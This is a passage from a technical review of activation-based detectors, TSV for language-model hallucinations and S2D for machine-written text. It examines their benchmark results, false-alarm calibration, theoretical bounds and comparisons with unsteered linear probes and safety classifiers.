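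Errors can also be predicted fairly well from the question alone, because a model gets some kinds of question wrong more often than others. *HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained linear probes on a model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it began its answer. On TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1-8B, the averaged probes reached an AUROC of 71.2% in predicting whether the answer would contain an error. TSV, which also uses the answer, reached 75.1% with labels from GPT-4o.

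The gap between these two figures is only a rough guide, because Guo and colleagues used a different judge, GPT-5.4, and trained on four fifths of the questions. Their result also had a standard deviation of 4.4 points across five test subsets. Still, the comparison raises the possibility that much of TSV's success with Llama comes from recognising difficult questions. The gap is wider with Qwen-2.5-7B (75.4% against 87.2%), so the answer itself may contribute more there.

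One way to test for such shortcuts is to train a classifier on the text alone and compare the detector with it. *PARALLAX* (2026) did this for every AUROC above 85% in its experiments with Llama-3.3-70B. One detector, DRIFT, scored above 85% on two datasets but did worse than the text classifier on both. None of the 11 baselines in the TSV paper is a classifier trained on the text alone. Adding one, along with a version of TSV that gets only the question, would show how much of the 84% depends on whether the answer is true.

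### TSV as a baseline in later papers

Later papers have used TSV as a baseline, with mixed results. Each proposes a competing detector, so its authors had more reason to tune their own method than TSV.

*Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (2026) tested TSV on TruthfulQA with Qwen3-8B, a newer model. TSV classified 74.6% of answers correctly, compared with 55.8% for CCS, but CCS had the higher area under the precision-recall curve, 77.6% against 68.0%. This curve plots precision, the share of flagged items that belong to the target class, against the share of that class that the detector finds. TSV's advantage over CCS looks less secure here than in Park and colleagues' own test with Qwen-2.5-7B, where TSV beat CCS by 19.4 points of AUROC.

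*LLM Hallucination Detection* (2025), which proposes a detector based on Fourier transforms, reports figures for perplexity, HaloScope and other baselines that nearly all match those in the TSV paper to the decimal. It probably reprinted them instead of rerunning the experiments, in which case the match doesn't confirm the original results.

### Longer answers and the location of errors

Park and colleagues list long answers as a limitation of their study. They suggest splitting a long answer into short question-answer pairs and running TSV on each, but did not test this. The split would need to be accurate, since TSV could not detect a false claim left out of the pairs.

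The nearest evidence comes from *TPA* (2025), which tested TSV on RAGTruth, a dataset of responses that models wrote from supplied documents. With Mistral-7B, TSV had an AUROC of 79.7%, within the range of its results on short answers. At the threshold used, it found only 55% of the hallucinated responses. Its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 67.6%, which implies that about 87% of the responses it flagged were hallucinated. The paper's own detector had an AUROC of 91.0% and found 92% of the hallucinated responses. Besides having longer responses, this task differs from the original one in that an error is usually a claim the documents don't support.

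TSV also gives one score for the whole answer, so a user who receives a warning still has to find the mistake. Park and colleagues propose comparing the scores just before and after each name or other entity in the answer, on the theory that a sudden change would point to the error. They have not tested this either.

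## How well does it detect machine-written text, and at what false-alarm rate?

When the training and test texts come from the same generator, S2D catches at least 98% of the machine-written texts while wrongly flagging 1% of the human ones. It is harder to know in advance whether the false positive rate will be close to 1% when the detector is run on a student's essay.

### Reading text from an unknown writer

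In the TSV experiments, the model that wrote an answer also processed it for classification. S2D can't do this, because nobody knows which model, if any, wrote a suspicious essay, and many commercial models don't expose their hidden states. Instead, it passes every text through one open observer model, by default Llama-3.1-8B. The observer's hidden states contain no information about how the text was written, so S2D works only if the observer processes human and machine prose differently.

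Signs of authorship can occur anywhere in a text, so S2D doesn't rely on the last token alone. It adds the vector at layer 11, then averages the hidden states of the last quarter of the tokens in each of the last eight layers. With $I$ for that set of tokens, the steered representation $z$ of a text $x$ is

$$z(x) = \frac{m(x)}{\lVert m(x) \rVert}, \qquad m(x) = \frac{1}{8\,|I|} \sum_{\ell=25}^{32} \sum_{t \in I} h_t^{(\ell)}(x)$$

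For a text of 267 tokens, the average length in the test set, this combines more than 500 hidden states into one direction.

Liang and Li chose late tokens because these can draw on more of the preceding text, and several layers to make the average more stable. Their tests only partly support this reasoning. S2D did well with a few tokens from the top few layers and with many tokens from many layers, but worse with combinations in between.

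At each training step, S2D first changes the vector slightly to make the correct labels of a batch of eight texts more probable. It then moves each prototype a tenth of the way towards the average representation of its class in that batch and rescales the prototype to length one. This adjusts the prototypes as the vector changes the representations. Training on 512 pairs of texts took under 13 minutes on one A100 GPU, and classifying a text took 0.3 seconds.

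### The score as a likelihood ratio

In S2D's statistical test, the null hypothesis is that a person wrote the text, and the alternative is that a machine did. To compare the two, S2D assumes that the steered representations of each class follow a von Mises-Fisher (vMF) distribution, which is the counterpart of a bell curve for directions:

$$p(z \mid c) = C(\kappa)\, \exp(\kappa\, \mu_c^\top z)$$

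Here $c$ is 1 for machine texts and 0 for human texts, and $\mu_c$ is the prototype of class $c$. The concentration $\kappa$ is larger when the representations lie closer to their prototype, and $C(\kappa)$ makes the probabilities add up to one.

A classical result, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, then gives the best test. Among all tests with the same false positive rate, none catches more machine texts than the one that puts a threshold on the ratio of the two densities. Taking the logarithm of that ratio gives

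$$\log \frac{p(z \mid 1)}{p(z \mid 0)} = \kappa\,\mu_1^\top z - \kappa\,\mu_0^\top z = \kappa\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0)^\top z$$

The factor $C(\kappa)$ cancels because both classes have the same concentration. The remaining $\kappa$ multiplies every score by the same positive number, which doesn't change their order, so S2D leaves it out. A text's score is its projection onto the difference between the prototypes:

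$$s(x) = (\mu_1 - \mu_0)^\top z(x)$$

In two dimensions, let the machine prototype be (1, 0) and the human prototype (0, 1). A text with the representation (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and a text at (0.6, 0.8) scores −0.2.

The final step of S2D takes a weighted sum of coordinates, as a linear probe does, so it is no more flexible than a probe. If S2D performs better, the cause must be the steered representations or how training chose the weights. The next section compares the two methods.

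The lemma applies only if the vMF assumption is true. Liang and Li found that unsteered representations have a single peak in each class, with similar concentrations for human and machine texts. This makes the assumption reasonable but doesn't establish it for steered representations. If the concentrations were unequal, the best score would still be a weighted sum, but the weights would be $\kappa_1\mu_1 - \kappa_0\mu_0$.

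### Results when the generator is familiar

The test texts come from the *DetectRL* benchmark (Wu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024). It contains 2,800 human texts from each of four sources: academic abstracts, news articles, short stories and Yelp reviews. These all predate ChatGPT, so a machine is unlikely to have written any of them. The machine texts come from four 2023 models: GPT-3.5-Turbo (the model behind ChatGPT at the time), PaLM 2, Claude Instant and Llama-2-70B.

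For each generator, Liang and Li trained S2D on 512 pairs of human and machine texts and tested it on 1,000 other pairs. They repeated this five times with new training samples and the same test set. The table shows the percentage of machine texts that each detector caught at a false positive rate of 1%. Detectors that required training were trained and tested on text from the same generator.

| Detector | Trained? | ChatGPT | Llama-2-70B | PaLM 2 | Claude Instant |
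|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | No | 73.0 | 80.3 | 69.3 | 5.5 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | No | 51.9 | 70.1 | 66.0 | 4.1 |
| Binoculars | No | 90.7 | 96.7 | 91.4 | 37.5 |
| IRM | No | 90.7 | 98.2 | 91.3 | 69.2 |
| RepreGuard | Yes | 99.8 | 99.4 | 85.4 | 85.9 |
| L2D | Yes | 100.0 | 99.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| S2D | Yes | 100.0 | 99.9 | 98.3 | over 99.9 |

The first four detectors need no training examples. Likelihood measures how probable the text is under the observer model, on the theory that machine prose is more predictable. Fast-DetectGPT compares that probability with those of alternative wordings, Binoculars compares the predictions of two models, and IRM compares an instruction-tuned model with its base model. S2D beat the best of these four by between about 2 points (on Llama-2-70B) and about 31 points (on Claude Instant). The table omits four other detectors that need no training examples,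 none of which ever came first.

S2D has an advantage over these methods because it uses 512 examples of the generator's prose. The detector in *RepreGuard* (2025) is a closer comparison. It subtracts the hidden states of human texts from those of paired machine texts and, in each layer, finds the main direction in which these differences vary. It then projects every token of a new text onto these directions and averages the results over tokens and layers. Like S2D, RepreGuard uses a frozen observer and a projection, but it adds nothing to the hidden states.

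RepreGuard nearly matched S2D on ChatGPT and Llama-2-70B but fell 13 to 14 points behind on the other two generators. Liang and Li don't seem to have put RepreGuard at a disadvantage, since its AUROC averaged 98.8% over the four generators in their experiment, compared with 96.3% in the original RepreGuard paper, which used the same benchmark and number of training pairs. But RepreGuard and S2D also average over different layers and tokens and choose their directions differently, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of steering alone.

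L2D and a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier did about as well as S2D. L2D has a language model rewrite each text several times and learns how far the rewrites differ from the original. It took about two seconds per text, not counting the time to produce the rewrites. When Liang and Li trained on mixed text from the four generators with as few as 16 pairs, L2D got much worse, while S2D still did well.

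AUROC hardly distinguishes the best detectors on this benchmark, so any remaining differences must appear at low false positive rates. S2D's AUROC was between 99.88% and 99.99%. Wu and colleagues had already measured an average of 99.4% for fine-tuned classifiers on text from plain prompts, and *SV-Detect*, a classifier on unsteered activations, reached at least 99.8%.

### Why false alarms matter

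Liang and Li, like *RepreGuard*, treat false alarms as the more serious error because they can lead to a misconduct charge against an honest student, while a missed text lets a cheating student go unpunished. An accused student also has little to respond to, since S2D gives the whole text one score and doesn't mark which passages look machine-written.

The share of accusations that are false depends heavily on how common cheating is. Suppose a university screens 10,000 essays, of which a machine wrote 100, with a detector that catches 98% of machine-written essays and flags 1% of human-written ones. It flags 98 machine-written essays and 99 human-written ones, so about half of the accusations are false. If a machine wrote 1,000 of the essays, the detector flags 980 of them and 90 human-written ones, so about 8% of the accusations are false.

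### Setting the threshold

The detection rates in the table assume a threshold that flags exactly ten of the 1,000 human test texts. Finding that threshold requires knowing which texts are human. A user doesn't know this about the texts to be screened, so someone has to set the threshold beforehand.

S2D does this with a separate calibration set of texts by people. Let $n$ be their number and $\alpha$ the target false positive rate. The threshold is the lowest value that no more than a share $\alpha$ of the calibration texts exceed:

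$$\hat\tau = \inf\Big\{\tau : \tfrac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : s(x_i) > \tau\} \le \alpha \Big\}$$

With 1,000 human-written calibration texts and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is the eleventh-highest score, so that exactly ten texts score above it. The calibration texts must not overlap with the training texts, because training lowers the scores of the human texts it uses. A threshold based on those scores would probably be too low and flag too many new writers.

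This step requires no machine-written text, so students' choice of generator affects the detection rate but not the false positive rate.

Liang and Li tried the procedure with a detector they trained and calibrated on a mixture of texts from all four generators and matching human texts. The target false positive rate was 1%, and the measured rates on the four test sets were 0.8%, 0.8%, 0.9% and 1.3%. S2D caught 92.1% of the texts from PaLM 2 and at least 99.9% of those from each other generator.

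They compared this with the threshold that maximises the Youden index (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) on labelled calibration texts. That threshold was stricter. It flagged at most 0.2% of human texts but caught only 85.7% of PaLM 2 texts. Its low false positive rate resulted from the data, since the user can't choose a particular rate with this method.

### What the false-positive guarantee allows

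A threshold from a finite sample will be slightly wrong. If the calibration set happens to contain unusually low-scoring writers, the threshold will be too low and the false positive rate too high. Liang and Li prove a limit on this error in their Theorem 3.1. With probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the choice of calibration texts,

$$|\text{FPR} - \alpha| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} + \frac{1}{n}$$

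where FPR is the true false positive rate on new human texts. For 1,000 calibration texts and 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), the right-hand side is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2000}} + \frac{1}{1000} \approx 0.043 + 0.001 = 0.044$$

The true rate may therefore differ from the target by up to 4.4 percentage points, so a university that aims for 1% is guaranteed only a rate below about 5.4%. In the example with 9,900 honest essays, that could mean more than 530 false accusations instead of 99. To guarantee a rate below 2%, the university would need about 18,600 calibration texts.

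The observed rates of 0.8% to 1.3% were much closer to the target than this. They agree with the theorem but hardly test it, because a rate of 4% would also agree. Liang and Li don't give the size of their calibration set, so the exact limit for this experiment can't be calculated.

The limit is loose because its proof uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the sampling error at every possible threshold at once. That error is largest near the middle of the scores, so the proof applies an allowance suited to the middle to a threshold far out in the tail. With 1,000 texts, the share above a fixed threshold has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points if the true share is 50%, but only 0.3 points if it is 1%.

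The same assumptions allow a more exact calculation. When the threshold is the eleventh-highest of 1,000 independent scores, the true false positive rate follows a beta distribution with parameters 11 and 990, whatever the shape of the score distribution. The true rate is therefore between about 0.55% and 1.8% in 95% of calibration sets. The observed rates are well within this range, and 1.8% is a more useful ceiling for a university than 5.4%.

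Neither calculation depends on steering or on the vMF assumption, so the same guarantee holds for Binoculars. The guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't show that a detector can recognize machine-written text. A detector that scored every text at random would also meet it, flagging about 1% of human texts and 1% of machine texts.

The calibrated false-alarm rate holds only if the calibration texts are a random sample of the writing the detector will later process. Even then, it is only an average over all writers. If a tenth of students write in a style that triggers false alarms 10% of the time, and the rest never trigger one, the overall rate is 1%. Calibration would not show that all the false alarms fall on that tenth.

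### The bound on missed texts

Liang and Li also prove a bound on the additional share of machine texts that S2D misses compared with an ideal detector (Theorem 3.3). The ideal detector uses the same vector but knows the true prototypes and the exact threshold.

One part of the bound comes from errors in the prototypes, which S2D estimates from small batches while the vector is still changing. This part shrinks with longer training and smaller prototype updates, as long as the vector changes much more slowly than the prototypes. The other part comes from calibration and shrinks with more calibration texts.

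Because both detectors use the same vector, the theorem doesn't show that training found the best vector, or even a good one. Suppose training ended with a vector so poor that the ideal detector missed 40% of machine texts. S2D could miss 41% and still satisfy the theorem, because the excess would be only one point. Only the experiments provide evidence that training finds useful vectors.

The theorem also requires stronger assumptions than the one about false positives. The representations of both classes must follow vMF distributions with a common concentration for every steering vector, and human scores must be neither too crowded nor too sparse around the threshold. Each prototype must also start within 0.25 of the true one. S2D starts its prototypes in random directions, which in thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles to the true ones, or about 1.4 away. A few dozen updates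 would probably bring the prototypes close enough, so the theorem might apply to training, but only after that point.

Even where its assumptions hold, the bound gives no usable percentage, because its hidden constant contains the factor $e^{2\kappa}$. Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so $\kappa$ is about 400 even if the representations are so scattered that their average cosine with the prototype is only 0.1. The factor is then around $e^{800}$, while the rate of missed texts can't exceed 100%. The theorem shows which settings reduce the excess error, but not its size.

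### Measuring one false alarm in 10,000

Liang and Li also report detection rates at a false positive rate of 0.01%, where S2D's lead is larger. When trained and tested on text from the same generator, S2D caught 99.9% of texts from ChatGPT, 99.8% from Llama-2-70B, 97.6% from PaLM 2 and 99.95% from Claude Instant. RepreGuard caught 84.1% from PaLM 2 and 81.5% from Claude Instant. The best training-free detector on Claude Instant, IRM, caught 35.1%.

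A test set with 1,000 human texts is too small to measure the detection rate at a 0.01% false-alarm rate directly, because a single false alarm is already a rate of 0.1%. Liang and Li interpolated linearly between the detection rate with no false alarms and the rate with one. Since 0.01% is a tenth of the way from no false alarms to one, the result is close to the share of machine texts that outscored every human text in the test set.

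A threshold just above the highest of 1,000 human scores gives a false positive rate of about 0.1% on average, not 0.01%, because the next human text has a 1 in 1,001 chance of scoring higher. When none of 1,000 human texts triggers an alarm, the true rate could be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. The benchmark figures are therefore better read as detection rates at roughly one false alarm per 1,000 human texts.

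To check the interpolation, Liang and Li collected 21,686 human and 20,000 machine-written texts from three other benchmarks. With this many human texts, a false-alarm rate of 0.01% means wrongly flagging about two of them, so they could measure the detection rate almost directly. S2D caught 38.5% of the machine texts by direct measurement and 38.6% by interpolation. RepreGuard caught 14.0% by both methods.

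The close agreement only weakly supports the original figures. In the large sample, the interpolation runs between two and three false alarms, where one more text makes little difference, but in the small sample it runs between zero and one. A better check would draw many sets of 1,000 human texts from the large sample, interpolate in each, and measure how far the results fall from 38.5%.

S2D caught at least 97.6% of machine texts on DetectRL at a nominal false-alarm rate of 0.01%, but only 38.5% on the larger collection. Some of the drop must come from the different texts and some may come from the stricter threshold, but this experiment can't separate the two. S2D still caught almost three times as many texts as RepreGuard on the larger collection.

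A university would need about 30,000 human-written texts for calibration to be 95% confident of a false-alarm rate below 0.01%, and it would have to set the threshold above all of their scores. Under Theorem 3.1, it would need more than 180 million texts to guarantee a rate below 0.02% for a target of 0.01%.

The same calibration would work for TSV, with truthful answers in place of human texts, but Park and colleagues report only AUROC and set no such threshold. Their validation sets of 100 questions would be too small for a strict threshold, because each has at most 100 truthful answers to calibrate on, and a single false alarm among them is a rate of at least 1%.

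## Is it better than a detector head trained on unsteered activations?

A separator vector is worth training only if it detects more than a classifier trained on the same model's unsteered hidden states. Both studies report that it does, but the gain is smaller in the better-controlled comparison. TSV scored 2 to 15 AUROC points higher than the only supervised method it was compared with, though the two differed in much more than the steering. S2D was compared with more similar methods and mostly scored a point or two higher.

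### What a fair comparison needs

Write $r_v(x)$ for the representation of text $x$ with the vector $v$ in place, and $r_0(x)$ for the same representation without it. A linear readout turns either one into a score:

$$s(x) = w^\top r_v(x) + b$$

A fair test trains the readout twice, once together with $v$ and once with $v$ fixed at zero, and compares the two detectors on new texts. Both detectors need the same observer model, labelled examples and number of tuning attempts. If the detector with the vector also learns from pseudo-labels (labels that the method itself assigns to unlabelled examples), as TSV does, the one without it should get them too.

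The comparison has to use new texts. Setting $v = 0$ turns the steered detector into the unsteered one, so if the readout is trained in both cases, the best steered detector fits the training texts at least as well as the best unsteered one, whether or not steering helps on new texts.

Both studies searched for a good layer at which to add the vector, so a fair comparison also needs a similar search over layers for the probe to read from. The choice of tokens matters too. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences. They tried six ways of combining the tokens, and the probe that used only the last token did consistently badly, so testing that probe alone would have underestimated how well a detector can work on unsteered activations.

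Finally, the readout should be the same. TSV and S2D both use a prototype rule, which compares a text with the average direction of each class. A detector head instead trains its weights directly to get the labels right. Crossing the two readouts with the presence or absence of a vector gives four kinds of detector:

| | Prototype rule | Directly trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | Both studies, as an ablation | SAPLMA in the TSV study; three classifiers in the S2D study |
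| Separator vector | TSV and S2D | Neither study |

TSV differs from SAPLMA in both the steering vector and the readout, as S2D does from a linear probe, so a difference in performance can't be attributed to either one alone. Training a classifier on steered representations would help separate their effects.

### Why the result could go either way

The steered representation contains no information about the class that the earlier hidden states lacked, so a separator vector can win only by making that information easier to use. The Jacobian $J(x)$, the table of slopes that describes how the later layers respond to a shift, shows how this might happen. With the prototypes $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ held fixed, a small vector changes a text's score approximately as follows:

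$$s(x; v) \approx s(x; 0) + g(x)^\top v, \qquad g(x) = J(x)^\top(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

This has the form of a linear classifier with weights $v$ and features $g(x)$, which measure how sensitive the text's score is to a small change in each coordinate of the hidden state. An ordinary linear probe has about the same number of weights but applies them to the hidden state itself. For small shifts, which method works better therefore depends on whether the classes are easier to separate by their sensitivities or by their hidden states, and there is no general reason why either should always be better.

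Trained vectors produce large shifts, so the formula only roughly describes TSV and S2D. But it suggests an extra baseline that takes little compute, a linear classifier trained on $g(x)$. If that classifier did as well as the full method, most of the benefit would come from the features and little from shifting the representations.

### TSV against SAPLMA

Park and colleagues trained SAPLMA, the network with three hidden layers, on the model's default embeddings with labels for all the training answers. They also trained a version of TSV with all the labels, which makes for a fairer comparison than the version with 32 or 64. These are the AUROCs, in percent:

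| Model | Dataset | Training answers (approx.) | SAPLMA | TSV, all labels | TSV's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | 510 | 78.2 | 85.5 | 7.3 |
| | TriviaQA | 7,370 | 83.7 | 87.2 | 3.5 |
| | SciQ | 650 | 77.3 | 88.6 | 11.3 |
| | NQ Open | 2,610 | 62.8 | 78.0 | 15.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | TruthfulQA | 510 | 81.7 | 88.7 | 7.0 |
| | TriviaQA | 7,370 | 82.0 | 84.2 | 2.2 |
| | SciQ | 650 | 81.5 | 84.8 | 3.3 |
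| | NQ Open | 2,610 | 67.9 | 76.2 | 8.3 |

TSV scored higher in all eight tests, by 7.3 points on average. Some of the leads are too large for sampling error to explain. The 15.2-point lead on NQ Open is about six times the standard error of the difference, if the classes are equal in size and the detectors' errors are independent. But on TruthfulQA, where the test set is small, the lead with Llama is less than twice the standard error.

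TSV, trained with only 32 or 64 labels plus its own pseudo-labels, beat SAPLMA trained on fully labelled data in seven of the eight tests. The exception was TriviaQA with Qwen, where SAPLMA led by 2.2 points. TSV also led by 4.4 to 19.5 points when GPT-4o supplied the labels, and by 0.5 to 16.6 points on the two larger models.

So TSV is clearly a better detector than this version of SAPLMA, but steering may not be the reason, because SAPLMA may be a weak example of a detector head. With hidden states of 4,096 numbers, SAPLMA's network has about 1.09 million weights, compared with 4,096 for TSV's vector. A network that large can easily memorise 510 answers. Overfitting could explain why TSV's lead is smallest on TriviaQA with both models, since TriviaQA has by far the most training data. However, it can't fully explain the results, because the lead is largest on NQ Open, which has the second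 most training data.

Some of SAPLMA's results look low even without comparing them to TSV's. On NQ Open with Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 62.8%, while HaloScope, which uses no labels, scored 62.7%. On SciQ with Llama-3.1-70B, SAPLMA scored 58.4% and HaloScope 60.3%. A classifier trained on hundreds or thousands of correct labels ought to beat a method that estimates them. If it doesn't, it may be using the wrong layer or need more regularisation (a penalty that discourages fitting noise).

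Park and colleagues ran the competing methods with the default settings from each method's original paper. For TSV, they chose the layer separately for each dataset and tuned nine other settings on TruthfulQA. They don't say which layer SAPLMA used.

The study also has no supervised linear probe. A probe with a penalty on large weights, trained at each layer and selected on the same 100 validation questions, would have been easy to add and much less prone to memorising the training set than SAPLMA. A probe trained on 32 labels would also be a useful comparison, because Park and colleagues present TSV mainly as a method for when labels are scarce but report no detector head trained on so few.

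### Why the unsteered ablation scored about 52%

In their ablation, Park and colleagues removed the vector and kept the prototype rule. With Llama-3.1-8B, this was the effect on AUROC:

| Version | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vector, labelled answers only | 52.2 | 50.8 | 54.1 | 50.8 |
| No vector, with pseudo-labels | 52.0 | 50.2 | 57.1 | 52.1 |
| Vector, labelled answers only | 80.9 | 80.8 | 82.0 | 71.2 |
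| Vector, with pseudo-labels (full TSV) | 84.2 | 84.0 | 85.8 | 76.1 |

They conclude that shaping the representations is critical for detecting hallucinations. The table shows that the prototype rule needs the vector, but not that the classes were inseparable without it, because SAPLMA reached 78.2% on TruthfulQA from unsteered embeddings of the same model. If SAPLMA used a middle layer, its score shows only that the information was present in that layer. Even then, the ablation would be poor evidence about the final layer, because its prototype rule could fail for two reasons on classes that a better classifier would separate.

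Removing the vector removes the only part of TSV that gradient descent trains. This leaves the two prototypes, which TSV computes as running averages over each class, and the line between two class averages can be a bad direction for telling the classes apart. Suppose each text has two coordinates. The first is unrelated to the class and has a standard deviation of 10. The second averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 16 labelled texts per class, the class averages of the first coordinate will typically differ by about 3.5 by chance, while those of the second differ by about 2. A rule that scores texts along the line between the averages therefore relies mostly on the first coordinate, and its AUROC is about 53%, compared with 99.8% for a classifier that uses only the second.

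The other reason is that TSV's training is too short for its prototypes to get close to the class averages. The prototypes start in random directions, and each update keeps 99% of the old prototype and adds 1% of the current class average. If the code follows these settings, the random direction still outweighs the class average by about five to one after the 20 updates on labelled answers alone, and by about 1.5 to one after the 40 further updates that include pseudo-labelled answers.

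Without a steering vector, the detector would thus compare each answer with two mostly random directions, and its AUROC would probably be near 50%, even if the embeddings were easy to separate. Random prototypes do much less harm when there is a vector, because gradient descent can train it to push the two classes towards whatever directions the prototypes have.

A better ablation would keep the steering vector at zero and either set each prototype to the exact average of its class or train the prototypes by gradient descent. Both versions would show how well the prototype rule can classify unsteered activations when it works as intended.

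### S2D against standard classifiers

The rule works fairly well without steering in an ablation from the S2D study that uses properly estimated prototypes. Liang and Li fitted it to ChatGPT texts and applied it to other generators. The scores of human and machine texts overlapped by 14.1% for Claude Instant and 18.3% for PaLM 2. If this is the area that the two distributions share, a well-placed threshold would misclassify about half that percentage of texts, or 7% and 9%. RepreGuard, also unsteered, had almost the same overlap (15.2% and 17.3%).

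S2D separated these texts much more clearly with its vector than without it. This shows that steering improves the prototype rule, but not whether the steered rule also beats a classifier that doesn't use prototypes. DetectRL provides little evidence on that, since several unsteered detectors already have AUROCs close to 100% on it.

Liang and Li therefore compared the two methods more directly on OpAI-Bench, a harder benchmark in which language models revise human documents in stages. The documents are abstracts, essays, news articles and reports, and the models are GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen3-8B. In the stages used here, a model has edited about 50%, 75% or 100% of the sentences. The task is to tell the revised version from the original.

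The baselines for S2D were logistic regression (a linear probe), a linear support vector machine (which finds the flat boundary with the widest margin between the classes) and a small neural network. All three used the same frozen Llama-3-8B, training texts and average over late tokens and layers as S2D, but no steering vector. Each cell below gives the AUROC and then the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, both in percent. A "new" generator is one that supplied no training texts.

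| Sentences edited | Generator | Logistic regression | Linear SVM | Small network | S2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Familiar | 92 / 45 | 91 / 43 | 92 / 50 | 94 / 44 |
| 50% | New | 87 / 34 | 87 / 33 | 88 / 37 | 90 / 38 |
| 75% | Familiar | 98 / 84 | 98 / 84 | 98 / 85 | 99 / 86 |
| 75% | New | 96 / 71 | 96 / 70 | 95 / 70 | 96 / 71 |
| 100% | Familiar | 99 / 89 | 99 / 90 | 99 / 91 | 99 / 92 |
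| 100% | New | 96 / 79 | 96 / 79 | 96 / 77 | 97 / 81 |

S2D came first in eight of the table's twelve comparisons, tied for first in three and lost one. It never led the best competitor by more than two points, but its one loss was by a larger margin. On half-edited texts from a familiar generator, the small network caught 50% of the revised documents and S2D caught 44%, slightly fewer than logistic regression.

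These margins are small compared with the likely error. The test set has 302 documents, so for a single generator a detection rate of 45% has a standard error of nearly three points. A false positive rate of 1% means about three false alarms, so the threshold depends on a handful of human texts. Averaging over generators reduces the error, and part of it cancels because all four detectors scored the same texts. But Liang and Li give no error bars for this comparison, and because the figures are rounded, a reported lead of one point could be anywhere from almost zero to almost two points.

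Still, the results mostly favor steering, and a real advantage of about one point would be unsurprising. That would be much smaller than the advantage the ablations suggest, because nearly all of the gap closes once a classifier is trained on the unsteered activations.

Even a real advantage might not come from steering. The training set has 1,024 texts, and each representation has 4,096 coordinates. With more coordinates than texts, a flat boundary can almost always separate the training texts perfectly, even if the labels are random. Many boundaries therefore fit the training texts perfectly, and logistic regression's accuracy on new texts depends on which one it finds. S2D's readout is more constrained because it must follow the class averages, so S2D could do better by overfitting less, even if steering doesn't make the classes easier to separate.

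The shared features could also favour S2D. They are averaged over the last eight layers, which suits a vector that is added at a middle layer and takes effect through later ones. A linear probe doesn't depend on later layers, so it might do better if trained directly on a middle layer.

Liang and Li acknowledge that the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of steering from that of the classifier. They could address this by training logistic regression on the steered representations and by reporting the unsteered prototype rule's results on OpAI-Bench. If logistic regression did no better with the steering vector than without it, S2D's advantage would probably come from its readout.

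### Detector heads on other safety tasks

Park and colleagues tested TSV only on hallucinations. Liang and Li say that S2D extends to other binary detection tasks, but they tested it only on machine-written text. Researchers have used ordinary detector heads more widely, and that work gives a better idea of how strong an unsteered baseline can be.

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B. The training data were synthetic conversations written by GPT-4o, while the six test sets came from other sources, including medical notes and attempts to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o also labelled the test sets, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. The probes' mean AUROC on these test sets exceeded 91%.

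One of their best designs was an attention probe, which learns how much weight each token should get:

$$s(x) = \sum_t a_t\, \theta_v^\top h_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{\exp(\theta_q^\top h_t)}{\sum_u \exp(\theta_q^\top h_u)}$$

The vector $\theta_v$ measures how high the stakes seem at token $t$, and $\theta_q$ determines how much that token counts. With only two vectors, the classifier is still very small, but it can give more weight to the relevant words in a long conversation. S2D weights every token in the last quarter of the text equally, and TSV uses one token, so an attention probe would be a useful comparison for both.

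The probes did less well when few false alarms were allowed. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language model used as a classifier caught 55%. Single words could also cause errors. One probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

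Detector heads can also learn from very few real examples. McKenzie and colleagues trained a probe on synthetic conversations, then trained it further on labelled conversations from the test domains. Its performance improved with as few as 32 of these, the same number of labels that TSV used on TruthfulQA. A fair test of TSV with few labels should therefore include a probe first trained on synthetic answers, since these are easy to produce.

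*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a study at Anthropic, gives some evidence that changing the model's computation can work better than a linear probe. The researchers trained classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts to detect requests for help with biological weapons, and tested them on disguised requests, including some written by human attackers. They compared linear probes on a large Claude model, a version of that model with only its final layer retrained, and smaller models trained as separate classifiers.

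Each detector's score was its average performance at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. The best linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier between 2% and 9% of the large model's size. The large model with one retrained layer matched a classifier a quarter of its size. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers did not clearly improve the score further.

A separator vector falls between these two approaches. Like the retrained layer, it changes what the model computes before the readout, but it has only one adjustable number per coordinate, while a full layer of a large model has millions in total. The retrained layer outperformed the probes, which shows that it was possible to improve on a linear readout in this task, but not how much of that improvement a single vector could achieve.

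Cunningham and colleagues also found large differences between linear probes. Averaging the activations over all tokens gave a probe that did worse than the smallest separate classifier, because a few dangerous sentences have little effect on the average of a long prompt. A better probe scored each token separately and kept a moving average $e_t$ of the scores $s_t$, using its highest value as the verdict:

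$$e_t = \tfrac{1}{2}s_t + \tfrac{1}{2}e_{t-1}, \qquad s(x) = \max_t e_t$$

If 20 consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 1 and the rest score 0, the plain average is 0.02, but the moving average passes 0.96 after the first five of those 20 tokens.

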